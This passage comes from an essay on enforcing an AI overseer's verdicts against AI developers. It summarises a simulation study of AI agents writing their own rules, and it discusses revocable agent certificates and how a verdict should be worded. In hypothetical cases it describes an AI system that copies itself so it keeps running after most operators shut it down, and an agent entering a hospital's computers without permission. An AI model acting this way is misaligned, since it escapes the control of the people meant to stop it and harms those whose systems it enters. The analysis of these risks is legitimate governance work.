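Copies of one AI system might coordinate better than people can. If they all reason the same way, they will tend to act on a verdict together or not at all, whereas people who decide independently seldom all act at once. But the copies would also make the same mistakes. If their developer were the ruler and had trained them to take its side, they would all fail to enforce a verdict against it.

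Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, offer some evidence on whether AI agents would create punishments for themselves. They put six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model released in 2025, into three simulated societies: a grid where agents gathered materials, a game in which they contributed to a shared fund, and a market. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes to a set of rules that started empty, and the group adopted those that won a majority. In 30 runs, the agents never proposed that one of them should bear a cost to punish another.

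In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted rules with penalties that somebody else would impose, such as an automatic cut in a low contributor's share. Nobody in the simulation carried out these cuts, so the rules had force only if agents chose to follow them, which is close to the problem Hamilton saw with judges.

In other runs, the researchers imposed rules that an automated search had found beforehand. For the shared fund, these rules required group members to contribute everything and to spend one token punishing anyone who did not. Groups under these rules scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.60.

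Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of that difference to punishment, but this is uncertain because their appendix reports no spending on punishment in any of the shared-fund runs. The threat of punishment may have been enough, as in Weingast's equilibrium, or the agents may simply have obeyed the instruction to contribute everything.

The figure of 30 also overstates the evidence. Only the ten shared-fund runs had an action specifically for punishing others, although agents on the grid could attack or steal. Punishing someone was risky because the simulation eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds. The agents voted without debating. The published count covers the rules in force at the end of each run, which the researchers sorted by keyword. Other AI models, or the same one with time to argue, might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that developers should not expect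 agents to invent joint enforcement unprompted.

Agents taught a fixed rule can keep following it after it becomes harmful. When the researchers changed the shared fund so that every contribution destroyed value, agents under the imposed rules kept contributing and scored 0.48, while those that could revise their rules scored 0.54. An AI audience would enforce an outdated rule more consistently than people would, perhaps with worse results.

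If millions of obedient agents cut off anyone an AI overseer condemned, its verdicts would take effect without public support. Hamilton thought judges posed little danger because they had no force of their own. An overseer backed by these agents would have a great deal of force, so somebody would have to restrain it.

### Split and inattentive audiences

The people who most distrust a developer are often not its customers, so it may lose nothing by angering them. Suppose a developer can survive losing 30 of its 100 customers, and a verdict against it divides the public evenly. If only 20 customers accept the verdict, the developer can ignore it even though half the public is against the company. Non-customers who accept the verdict could still vote for a government that would regulate the company, but then ordinary law would constrain it rather than a joint refusal to buy from it.

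Disagreement over whether to enforce a verdict does more damage when the ruler is an AI system that can run anywhere. A company suffers when a third of its customers leave, but an AI system that loses a third of its operators may keep running with the others, and if it can copy itself, one willing operator might be enough. Nearly all operators then have to act on the verdict, unless a few cloud companies or chip suppliers control what every copy needs. Those firms are easier to coordinate, but they also earn money by keeping the system running.

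Inattention usually favours the ruler, because subscriptions renew and software keeps running unless somebody acts. The overseer could try to reverse this. A contract might suspend payments automatically after an adverse verdict, so that customers would have to act to keep paying. For AI agents, Hadfield and colleagues suggest adapting the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, which the issuer can revoke. If other agents refused to deal with any system that lacked a valid certificate, people who had never heard of the verdict would still help enforce it.

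### What a useful verdict would contain

An overseer's verdict should be based on a rule that the audience has already seen. If the overseer announces the rule and the breach on the same day, customers have to decide whether the rule is fair before they can decide what to do about the breach, and they will expect one another to disagree. Quoting a rule that the developer accepted is better still, because the developer's supporters then find it harder to call the rule an attack.

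An overseer's reasons for its verdict help the members of the audience who were not harmed. A bank that reads why the overseer condemned the theft of a hospital's data can judge whether the overseer would also act if the bank's data were stolen. Reasons also let specialists check the evidence and tell others what they think. But people can interpret a long technical report in different ways, so the overseer should state the finding in one sentence at the top and give the reasons below it.

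A date lets people know when to act and when to check whether others have acted. If a developer promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, anyone could ask for the auditor's name on 1 January.

The overseer should also name the consequence, because people who agree that a company has done wrong may still respond in different ways. If some customers complain, some cut their spending and others wait for a new law, the company may survive. In a usable verdict, the overseer might state that an agent entered a hospital's computers without permission, that this broke a published rule, and that the developer must withdraw the agent by noon on 10 March. If the developer doesn't, the firms on an attached list will stop paying it until it does.

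Those firms could sign a pledge in advance that takes effect only if enough others sign, so none would end up challenging the developer alone. In the two-group game, a victim who signed would get 7 if the other group joined and 2 if it did not. It could get only 2 by acquiescing, so even a slight chance of support would justify signing. In a single round, a beneficiary would still refuse to sign, because it would get 7 if the pledge took effect and 9 if it kept quiet.
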